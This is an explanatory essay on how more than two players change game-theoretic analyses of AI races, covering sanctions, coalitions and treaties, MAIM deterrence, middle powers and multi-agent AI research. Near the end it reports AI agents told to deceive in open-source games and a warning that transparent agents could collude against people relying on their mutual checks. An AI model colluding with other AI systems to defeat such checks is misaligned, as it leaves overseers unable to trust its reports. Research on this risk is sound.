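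In a fixed group, spending the token on punishment may be a good investment, because a defector who reforms raises everyone else's earnings by 8 per round. In a group that is about to break up, the benefit goes to the defector's next partners. Punishing is then a contribution to a shared benefit, and each member is tempted to leave it to others. For this reason, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, treat the willingness to punish at a loss as an evolutionary puzzle. Punishers lose little when there are enough of them, because few people then defect, but the first punisher in a group full of defectors has to spend a lot and gets little help.

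People also punish cooperators, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Students in Zurich sometimes punished those who had given more than the average, but too rarely to matter much. Participants' answers to a questionnaire suggested several reasons, including mistakes, a wish to earn more than the others, and revenge by free riders who assumed that cooperators had punished them. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar experiment in sixteen cities around the world. They reported in 2008 that participants in some cities punished high contributors about as severely as free riders, and that contributions were lower where this was common.

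The Zurich design also protected punishers from targeted revenge, because participants never learned who had punished them. Rival companies and states would usually know who had penalized them. The experiments therefore show that targeted penalties can support cooperation in small groups of anonymous people, but not that they will do so among a handful of powerful actors with long memories.

### Answering a developer that breaks a slowdown

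Suppose ten developers have agreed to slow down, each getting 7.5 per round, and one of them accelerates. It now gets 9 and the others get 6.5. If one developer retaliates by accelerating too, both accelerators get 8, so the first is still better off than under the agreement, while the other eight fall to 5.5. Two developers must retaliate to bring the first one's payoff below 7.5, to 7, and that leaves the seven that kept the agreement with 4.5 each. The two that retaliated also get 7, so they have little reason to return to restraint unless the others threaten them in turn.

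A sanction that took 2 from the offender alone would have the same deterrent effect. The offender would get 7, and the other nine would stay at 6.5, minus whatever they gave up to impose the sanction. If that came to 0.9 in total, each would contribute 0.1. Each would still prefer that the others contributed, but 0.1 is small compared with the 1 per round that each loses while the offender continues.

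Advanced chips, cloud computing and access to other companies' models are natural candidates for targeted punishment, because a supplier can refuse one customer and serve the rest. But a supplier cannot withhold chips that it has already delivered, and refusing to sell more loses it sales unless it finds another buyer. Withholding safety research from an offender may endanger everybody, because it could make the offender less safe. Developers also profit from cutting off a rival whether or not the rival has broken the agreement, because they compete with each other. This gives them a motive for antisocial punishment that the students in Zurich mostly lacked.

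The calculations about mistakes apply here too. Suppose the ten developers review compliance every quarter, and each has a 1% chance per quarter of appearing to break the agreement when it has not. If any apparent breach ends the slowdown, the slowdown will last about two and a half years on average, even if all ten intend to keep the agreement. Small sanctions that end when the developer returns to compliance would let the agreement survive such errors. But they would be a weaker deterrent, especially for a developer that expects to reach AGI, which would end the game, before the sanctions have harmed it much.

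## Coalitions, treaties and third parties

In August 2019 the United States ended a 1987 treaty with Moscow that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials pointed to Russian violations, but *Multilateral Arms Races* (Zagare, 2021) says the main strategic target was China. China had never signed the treaty and was building missiles that the United States could not match in Asia without violating it. A two-player model of the treaty leaves out this motive because it includes only the United States and Russia.

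With three or more players, some of them can agree among themselves, either against the others or without them. A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their choices. Two players can form only one coalition, which includes both of them, while three players can form four and ten can form 1,013.

### Splits that a majority can overturn

Suppose three players, A, B and C, vote on how to divide 1, and any two of them can impose a division. If they start with a third each, A and B can vote to take half each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, which both prefer. B, who now has nothing, can offer C half, and so on.

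No division ends this process. For a division to survive, every pair must hold the whole 1 between them, since otherwise the pair could vote to take it. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5, but only 1 is available. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members, and in this game it is empty. If two players divide 1 and both must agree, every division is in the core, because neither can gain unless the other loses.

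The three-player game becomes stable if A has a veto, meaning that A must belong to every winning pair. The only split in the core then gives A everything, because B and C keep outbidding each other for A's vote.

### Treaties that members want to keep

Unlike a divided prize, a slowdown in AI development also benefits developers outside the agreement. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in 1994 for environmental treaties that no outside authority enforces. Such a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, the members do what is best for them as a group and reconsider whenever the membership changes.

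In the earlier example with ten developers, each developer that shows restraint gives up 2.5 and adds 1 to every developer's payoff, including its own. If three developers agree to show restraint, each member gets 0.5 and each of the seven outsiders gets 3. If one member leaves, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left drops from 0.5 to 0. An outsider that joined would fall from 3 to 1.5. The agreement therefore stays at three members, the smallest group for which restraint is worthwhile, although all ten would get 7.5 each if they all joined. It is also unclear which three will sign, since every developer would rather be an outsider.

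Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from them. Raising the payoff lost through restraint has this effect in the example.

| Cost of restraint | Members of the stable agreement | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Payoff each if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 1.5 |

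When restraint means giving up a lot, an agreement is worthwhile only if nearly everyone takes part, so any departure would end it. This gives members a reason to stay, but they gain little from the agreement.

With the cost at 2.5, an agreement of all ten developers fails because the other nine would continue without one that left. The nine would still earn 6.5 each, while the leaver would earn 9. They could threaten to end the agreement if anyone left, but each of them would lose 6.5 by carrying out the threat. A participation threshold of ten, as in an assurance contract, makes the threat a term of the treaty. This works only if something stops the nine from lowering the threshold later. Otherwise, once one developer had refused to sign, the rest would gain by drafting a new treaty with a lower threshold, and a developer that expected this would refuse.

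Side payments can also enlarge the agreement. Once there are three members, an outsider loses 1.5 by joining, no matter how many others have joined, but its restraint gives each of the three founders 1. The founders can therefore pay it 1.5 and still gain 1.5 between them. If they recruit all seven outsiders this way, each recruit ends up with 9 and each founder with 4. Each founder would then rather be a recruit. If one left and waited for an offer, it could expect to get one, because the two remaining founders would each earn 1.5 by paying all eight recruits and nothing if the agreement collapsed. So the founders have to bind themselves to stay before they start paying.

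Trade penalties make staying out less attractive. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, and each restriction lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.25. Three members can impose a loss of only 0.75, half of what an outsider saves by not joining. Seven can impose a loss of 1.75, so the last three developers join. The agreement now has two stable sizes, three and ten, and the difficulty is getting from three to ten. Members also lose trade when they impose penalties. If a member loses 0.1 for every outsider it penalises, three members facing seven outsiders lose 0.7 each, which is more than they gain from the agreement. Seven members facing three outsiders lose only 0.3 each, well below their gain.

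### A three-state arms race

Zagare's three-state arms race has the same structure. A state that holds back loses 1, and all three states share equally in benefits of 2, such as lower international tension.

| States that hold back | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each that arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Arming is each state's dominant strategy, so the game is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. If one state arms whatever happens, the other two still face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Zagare takes this as a sign that adding a third state makes an arms race much harder to stop.

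The smallest group that gains by holding back here has two members, because one state's restraint creates benefits twice as large as what that state gives up. If that ratio were below 1.5, no pair would gain by holding back without the third state, and if it were above 3, every state would hold back without any agreement.

Zagare considers even a worthwhile pair unstable, because either state could raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by arming while its partner holds back. The same pair is stable by Barrett's test, because the partner would start arming too and both would end up with 0. The two analyses differ only in whether the partner finds out and responds in time. An arms treaty between two of three states therefore depends heavily on inspection, and so would an AI treaty.

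The political scientist Norman Schofield showed in 1975 that a coalition of this kind can always offer the remaining states enough to join without making its own members worse off. In Zagare's example, the pair offers the third state a payoff of 5/3, more than the 4/3 it gets by arming alone. That leaves 2/3 for each of the original two, twice what each had before.

Zagare compares this with the naval conferences of the 1920s and 1930s. At Washington in 1921, the United States and Britain quickly united behind an American plan to stop building large warships for ten years and to fix their fleets and Japan's at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan wanted 10:10:7 but accepted the plan after the other two let it keep a newer battleship and promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases. At Geneva in 1927, the Americans and the British could not agree on what equality in cruisers meant, and the conference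 failed. They settled that question in 1929, and Japan joined them in agreeing to new limits at London in 1930. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving, and both treaties expired in 1936.

The conferences support the claim that an agreement can start with two powers and grow, though three conferences among the same powers are weak evidence. Japan's exit also fits the model, because the payments do not remove the temptation to arm. In the example, a founder that armed while still paying its share would get 1 instead of 2/3. Zagare concludes that the conditions for ending such a race are quite restrictive, and that a nuclear agreement between the United States, Russia and China is possible in theory but would not be easy to reach.

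### Gaining more than a rival

A government may reject an agreement that would benefit it if a rival would gain more. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this concern for relative gains blocks cooperation most when there are only two states, and less when there are more.

A stag hunt with payoffs of 4.5, 4, 2 and 1 can become a prisoner's dilemma if each state subtracts a fraction *w* of the other states' average payoff from its own. With two states, betraying a partner that cooperates lowers the traitor's original payoff by 0.5 and the partner's by 3.5, so betrayal becomes the better choice when *w* is above one seventh. If *w* is 1, the game is zero-sum, and no agreement can benefit both states.

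If ten states play this game in pairs, with a separate choice for each partner, betraying one partner still lowers a state's own payoff by 0.5, but it lowers the average payoff of the nine other states by only 0.39. Even a state with *w* equal to 1 therefore does better by keeping its word. With three states, a state gains from betrayal only if *w* is above two sevenths. A two-player model is too pessimistic here because it leaves out the other states, which a cooperating pair can pull ahead of.

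This argument is good for trade agreements but weaker for an AI race. It assumes that a state can betray one partner at a time. If accelerating instead lowers a state's own payoff by 0.5 and that of each of the nine others by 3.5, the others' average also falls by 3.5, and betrayal is again worthwhile once *w* is above one seventh. The argument also assumes that a state compares itself with all the others equally. If the American government compares itself only with China, the other countries no longer affect the calculation and the two-player result applies again. The same happens if the others form a bloc. A state that expects the winner of the race to dominate everyone will worry about its strongest rival, however many weak ones there are.

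### Three marksmen

Adding a player can also make strength a disadvantage. Suppose three marksmen hit their targets 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and all fire once, simultaneously, each at the stronger of the other two. The best marksman is fired at by both others and survives with probability 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The second best is fired at only by the best and survives 10% of the time. Nobody fires at the weakest, who is certain to survive. If the two best faced each other without the weakest, the better one would survive 20% of the time and the other 10%.

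If the shooters keep firing until at most one is left, the worst shot survives about 87% of the time and the best only 1.5%. The two best shots could agree to aim at the worst one first, which would cut his chance of survival to 2%, but each would then have to face the other, his most dangerous opponent. These odds depend on everyone shooting and on everyone seeing who is strongest. States have other options, but a country that leads in a technology its rivals fear may still have to worry about several of them at once.

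### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction with several powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner sole control of ASI. They might start with cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as a regime for the United States and China in particular.

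Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect an American ASI to disempower it. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. If that happens, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

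Delaney notes that the logic applies to any pair of rivals and that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it cannot compete in AI otherwise. If Russia shares China's fears and independently has the same 60% chance of acting on them, the chance that at least one of the two acts is 84%, and Delaney's total rises from 25% to about 35%.

But China and Russia would not decide independently if each could leave the sabotage to the other. Stopping the project protects both, but only the saboteur risks retaliation, so they face a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every rival gains 10 if the project is stopped, and the saboteur loses 4. A single rival would certainly act. If two rivals randomise, both hold back 16% of the time, and if four do, all hold back 29% of the time. This problem matters most for missile strikes, which are costly and hard to hide. For cheap and secret cyberattacks,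 the unilateralist's curse is the likelier problem. If each of four rivals independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a threat, the project faces a 19% chance of attack.

Attribution is also harder with several suspects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer an objection by Peter Wildeford and Delaney that states could not reliably identify an attacker or retaliate against it. They reply that MAIM depends on neither, because its purpose is to disrupt a project before it succeeds, and a developer that expects sabotage has reason to slow down regardless of who would carry it out.

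This reply works for the threat itself, with any number of rivals, but it is less convincing for the rest of Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal. They want states to begin with mild sabotage, so that early attacks serve as warnings. In a two-power world, the United States could guess that an unexplained attack came from China and ask what China wanted. With four possible attackers, it would not know whose limit it had crossed or whom to negotiate with. One state could also attack and let another take the blame, and American retaliation might then hit an innocent country.

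All of this assumes that states can see how far their rivals have got, which Jason Ross Arnold doubts in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Two states watching each other need two intelligence efforts, three need six, and five need twenty. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but attribute the danger to ASI races in general. They say MAIM would reduce it through inspections and by having states hold back from protecting their projects against sabotage. Leaving a project exposed reassures the rival when there are only two powers, but when there are more, it also exposes the project to every other state, including those that would rather steal the model than stop the project. If developers respond by hardening their projects against cyberattacks, only missiles remain as a threat, a situation that Dung and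 Hellrigel-Holderbaum call dangerously unstable.

A third power able to build ASI also makes it harder to back down. Delaney thinks the United States would accept a slowdown more readily if China agreed to slow down as well. Both would also need the third power's agreement. Russia is an awkward case because it has little AI development of its own to give up in exchange. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in this position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

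### Middle powers

Most countries can neither build ASI nor stop a superpower from building it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, examines what these middle powers can do. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous development, that AI will automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, and that the best AI will then improve fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Under these assumptions, the superpowers race until one dominates the world, somebody loses control of the technology, or a state that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

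Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have some leverage because AI developers depend on their part of the chip supply chain. While that lasts, they resemble the player with a veto. But the paper predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, which the paper describes as an unreliable deterrent. These countries could set only vague limits, and the only penalty for crossing them would be catastrophic.

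The remaining strategy, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to side with a superpower. It succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If each of these were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41%.

These results are bleak largely because of the assumption that a lead can only grow. Delaney points out that a country might keep up by following quickly or by stealing models, in which case nobody would dominate. Allies also look less helpless if ASI is far off. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its capital and energy to bargain for access to advanced American models. That leverage would matter much less to a superpower that already had ASI.

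A follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes that these countries act together. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. If a country pursued more dangerous research outside the agreement, members would escalate to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

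The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. In the example of ten developers, this threshold avoids imposing penalties while the coalition has only three members and cannot sustain them. The paper predicts that membership will become more attractive as the coalition grows, until each superpower can badly damage the others by joining and the last holdouts face isolation. In the example, this growth would take the coalition from three members to ten.

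Members would impose penalties together, so that any retaliation falls on all of them. If a superpower's countermeasures cause the coalition a total loss of 10 and twenty members share it equally, each loses 0.5. However, the superpower can aim all its countermeasures at one member, or offer that member a private deal, as C did with A when they were dividing 1. If a coalition is just above the 20% threshold, a single departure could leave it too small, according to the paper, to put real pressure on a superpower. The paper also says that even complete isolation may not stop superpowers once they believe that ASI is within reach, so the treaty has to come early.

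In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way the United States would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He praises the proposal's honesty about what success would take, including threats by middle powers to sabotage an ally's critical infrastructure. His objection is strongest in the early stages, when members have the least leverage and the most to lose. It would be weaker against a coalition that already included a superpower, but the proposal has to work without one at first.

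Other proposals would have middle powers pool their strengths instead of pressuring anyone. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that several countries develop advanced AI together, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Such a partnership would reduce its members' dependence on the superpowers and avoid a separate race among the members. But unless it replaced an existing project, it would also add a team to the race at the frontier, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra team usually makes every team less careful.

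## When the players are AI agents

AI systems first became famous for beating people at checkers, chess and Go, which are all two-player zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In such a game, a developer can aim for an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Adding a third player removes this guarantee and also causes problems for the main methods that researchers have designed to help AI agents cooperate.

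### The minimax guarantee

Suppose Row and Column each choose heads or tails. Column pays Row 2 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails. If the choices differ, Row pays Column 1. If Row picks heads 40% of the time, it earns 0.2 on average whatever Column does, because 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 when Column chooses heads and 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 when Column chooses tails. Column can also pick heads 40% of the time, which holds Row to 0.2 on average whatever Row does.

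This number is the value of the game. In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value against any opponent, so the player doesn't need to predict or trust anyone. But it may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. If Column always chose heads, Row could earn 2 per round by doing the same, but the equilibrium strategy would earn only 0.2.

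Now suppose three players, A, B and C, each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. Tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium strategy for each player, and each then averages 0. But if B and C always choose heads while A tosses a coin, A is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 on average. A could avoid this loss by always choosing heads too. If B and C secretly follow the same fair coin toss, however, A loses 1 on average whatever it chooses. The game is still zero-sum, but A's equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its equilibrium payoff, because B and C can form a coalition.

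The players can also lose by choosing different equilibria. All three choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is all three choosing tails. If A chooses tails while B and C choose heads, A loses 2, even though each player's choice is part of an equilibrium. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Facebook AI gives the example of players who must space themselves evenly around a ring. They can do this in infinitely many ways, so players who each work out an arrangement separately will probably end up unevenly spaced.

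A modeller can make any game zero-sum by adding a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the others' total, so we learn very little about a game with three or more players from knowing that it is zero-sum. Here is the prisoner's dilemma with such a player added, whose payoff is listed last.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3, −6 | 1, 4, −5 |
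| Row defects | 4, 1, −5 | 2, 2, −4 |

Every cell adds up to zero, yet Row and Column face the same dilemma as before. Adding a passive player also helps explain why equilibria are harder to compute in games with more players. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, note that nobody has found an efficient general method for finding an equilibrium in two-player games that are not zero-sum. Zero-sum games with three or more players are at least as hard, because adding a passive player can turn any of those two-player games into a three-player zero-sum game.

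Games whose payoffs add up over pairs are an exception. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others and receives the sum of its payoffs, and all players' totals add up to zero. Standard optimisation methods find equilibria of these games quickly, however many players there are. The full guarantee holds only if every pair's game is itself zero-sum and each player can choose a separate action for each partner. If a player must use one action against everyone, its equilibrium strategy may still leave it exposed.

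### Poker and Diplomacy

Six-player poker lacks the guarantee, but Pluribus still beat professionals at it. The program developed its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, then searched ahead during each hand. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, and came out ahead. Each had won more than $1 million at poker. In another test, professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program.

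Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, acknowledges that the program's algorithms may not converge to an equilibrium with six players. The developers aimed instead to beat people in practice. Poker suits this approach because its rules forbid players from working together, so nobody at the table could do to Pluribus what B and C do to A. The result is therefore weak evidence about games in which opponents can form coalitions.

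In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Hardly anyone wins without allies. In 2021, researchers at Facebook used self-play and no human data to train an agent called DORA on a version of the game without messages. DORA became better than people at a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. Self-play had taught it to coordinate with copies of itself, much as players might all learn to choose tails and then meet a group that chooses heads.

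*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, an agent that combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Cicero inferred the other players' intentions from their conversations and wrote messages that served its own plans. Its planning method kept its moves close to those of human players. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

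That is a strong result, but it doesn't show that Cicero was good at making allies. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games with people and reported in 2024 that Cicero outplayed them tactically but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Neither Pluribus nor Cicero was designed to make the whole group better off, and an agent that wins at Diplomacy does so at the other players' expense.

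### Shaping how other agents learn

Most learning agents treat the other players as a fixed part of the environment. When two such agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually learn to defect, because defecting earns each a higher reward against the other's current behavior. An agent that uses opponent shaping accounts for the other player's learning and acts partly to influence that learning.

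Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with a method called LOLA, in which an agent estimates the other agent's next learning step and how its own behaviour would change that step. A later method, SHAPER, doesn't need to know how the other agent learns. It plays a long series of games against an agent that adjusts after each game, but adjusts its own strategy only when the series ends. SHAPER therefore benefits from a strategy that scores poorly in early games but trains the other agent to behave in a way that raises SHAPER's score in later ones.

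*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods with three, four and five players. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and 2 for each other player who cooperates. With these payoffs, extra players might make shaping harder. If a shaper copies a single learner's last move, the learner gives up 1 by cooperating and gets 2 in return. With four learners, a shaper that cooperates in proportion to how many of them cooperated gives each learner only a quarter of that return, or 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gives up. The shaper could instead cooperate only when all four learners do, but then no learner gains by being the first to cooperate.

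Souly and colleagues put one shaper among ordinary learners in four kinds of game. In most of them, total payoffs were higher with SHAPER than with LOLA. With three players, SHAPER always exploited the others, earning more than they did. With four or five players, its success varied, and the advantage of both methods over ordinary learning shrank as the group grew. SHAPER had the most difficulty in two games where a majority had to cooperate before anyone benefited.

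Factors other than the number of players also mattered. One of these games required three cooperators with either four or five players. If every player chooses at random, at least three cooperate 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% of the time in a group of five. Agents that learn by trial and error should therefore find cooperation more easily in the larger group. The other game, which Souly and colleagues call a stag hunt, also rewards free riders. With five players, once three others hunt, a player gets 3.6 by staying home and 1.8 by joining them.

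Several shapers in one group did not reliably do better than one. In the prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs were highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When shapers were in the majority, they exploited the remaining learners so heavily that the group did worse overall. In a game where one player can clear the snow for everyone, more shapers helped because together they could push a learner into clearing it. In the two games that needed a majority, two shapers coordinated successfully in groups of three but failed in larger groups.

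Researchers have since made shaping easier to use with more agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes advantage alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues published in 2025. An action's advantage to a player is how much better it is for that player than what the player would otherwise expect. An ordinary learner repeats actions with a high advantage to itself, *Aᵢ*. Advantage alignment adds a second term:

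*Aᵢ* + *βγ* × (the agent's own past advantages) × (the other players' advantages, added together).

Here *β* sets the strength of the effect, *γ* is the discount factor, and older advantages count for less. The second term favours actions that help the other players if the game has gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt them if it has gone badly. Between two players, this is a form of reciprocity. In a larger group, the formula gives every other player the same weight, so it doesn't distinguish the player who caused the harm from those who cooperated. Retaliation in groups has the same problem when each player can only choose a single action that affects everyone.

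*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies shaping to large language models (LLMs), but with only two players, a shaper and an ordinary learner.

### Agents that read or run each other's programs

Unlike people, AI agents could also show one another the code that determines their choices. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other players' programs as input and then chooses an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by replacing its own.

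The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, with any number of players. His result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games. But the programs are fragile. In a group of ten, one extra space in one player's code would make the other nine defect.

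Proofs offer a way around this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Two DupocBots cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though this seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. However, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

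Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that simulate one another. The two-player version, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *ε* and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. If both players use it and *ε* is 0.1, the chain ends after an average of nine simulations, and both cooperate. With the same *ε*, it cooperates only 10% of the time against a program that always defects.

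With three players, each program has two others to simulate. At *ε* = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so there would be more than 350 at the tenth level, and the process might never end. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, solves that problem but creates another, which Cooper and colleagues show with an example. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects, its payoff depends on which of the other players respond.

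| Response to player 2's defection | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Only player 1 punishes it | 8 |
| Only player 3 defects in return | 8 |
| Both respond | 5 |

Both responses are necessary to make defection unprofitable, and player 1 has to punish the right player. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds that player 2 defects, player 2 may be the offender or may be responding to a defection by player 3. A program that simulates only one of the other players can't distinguish the two cases.

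Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in, then simulates every player in all the earlier rounds to identify who defected first. The simulations must end because each one takes place in an earlier round than the program that started it. The same simulations recur, so a program that stores their results can finish in a reasonable time. With this design, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player a strictly better payoff than the others could hold it to, for any number of players.

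Without shared random numbers, the result is weaker. In another example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14. Two pirates who each hire a lawyer can enforce a split of 9 each, but one lawyer alone achieves nothing. Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability three quarters. The other two programs can detect this only by simulation, and each detects it three quarters of the time, independently of the other. Both therefore hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by running off themselves, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 it would get by cooperating. The threat of punishment fails because the other two must act together and have no way to coordinate.

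Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain all of Tennenholtz's outcomes without shared random numbers. The exception is again games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. The game in which each of ten developers gives up 2.5 to add 1 to everyone's payoff meets this condition, but a game in which a safety standard works only once everyone adopts it does not.

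Later work has mostly gone back to two players. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first asked language models to read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time with comments and revealing names removed from the code. The researchers then had pairs of agents write programs, read each other's code and rewrite their own over ten stages. Agents instructed to deceive did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

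Duclaux and colleagues also limit their analysis to two players, but drop the assumption that each program can read all of the other's code. An agent might only know, for example, that the other belongs to the same family of models. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They think this could be dangerous if the agents are supposed to check each other's work, because cooperation would then be collusion against the people relying on those checks.

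Transparency can also help a player who makes threats. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 result that being able to simulate others sometimes leaves players worse off for this reason. In chicken, for instance, a program that never swerves gains when its rival can simulate it, much as a driver gains by moving first.

### People in a two-player AI race

Agents that learn or prove theorems are easier to analyse than people and language models, whose behaviour researchers have to measure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people compete in two-player races. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five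 rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level.

The winner of a race could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the setting. Even at 90%, players had a strong incentive to make an unsafe choice. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe get 59 each. If one makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing everything, and gets about 99 on average, while the other gets less than 9.

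Before collecting the data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would make fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. In every version of the analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the two most complete versions, race position had a statistically significant effect in one (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). Because the analysis was exploratory, both patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

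The opponent's last move is also a simple signal only because there is one opponent. In a race with four rivals, some may have played safe and others unsafe on the last move, and the experiment can't show which of them people would follow.

### Language models in races with up to five players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race and extended it to five players. With two players, the average rate of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The human rate was 56%, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%, but individual people varied far more than separate runs of most models.

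For larger groups, Pham and colleagues tested only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, each playing against copies of itself. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development over 180 races.

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

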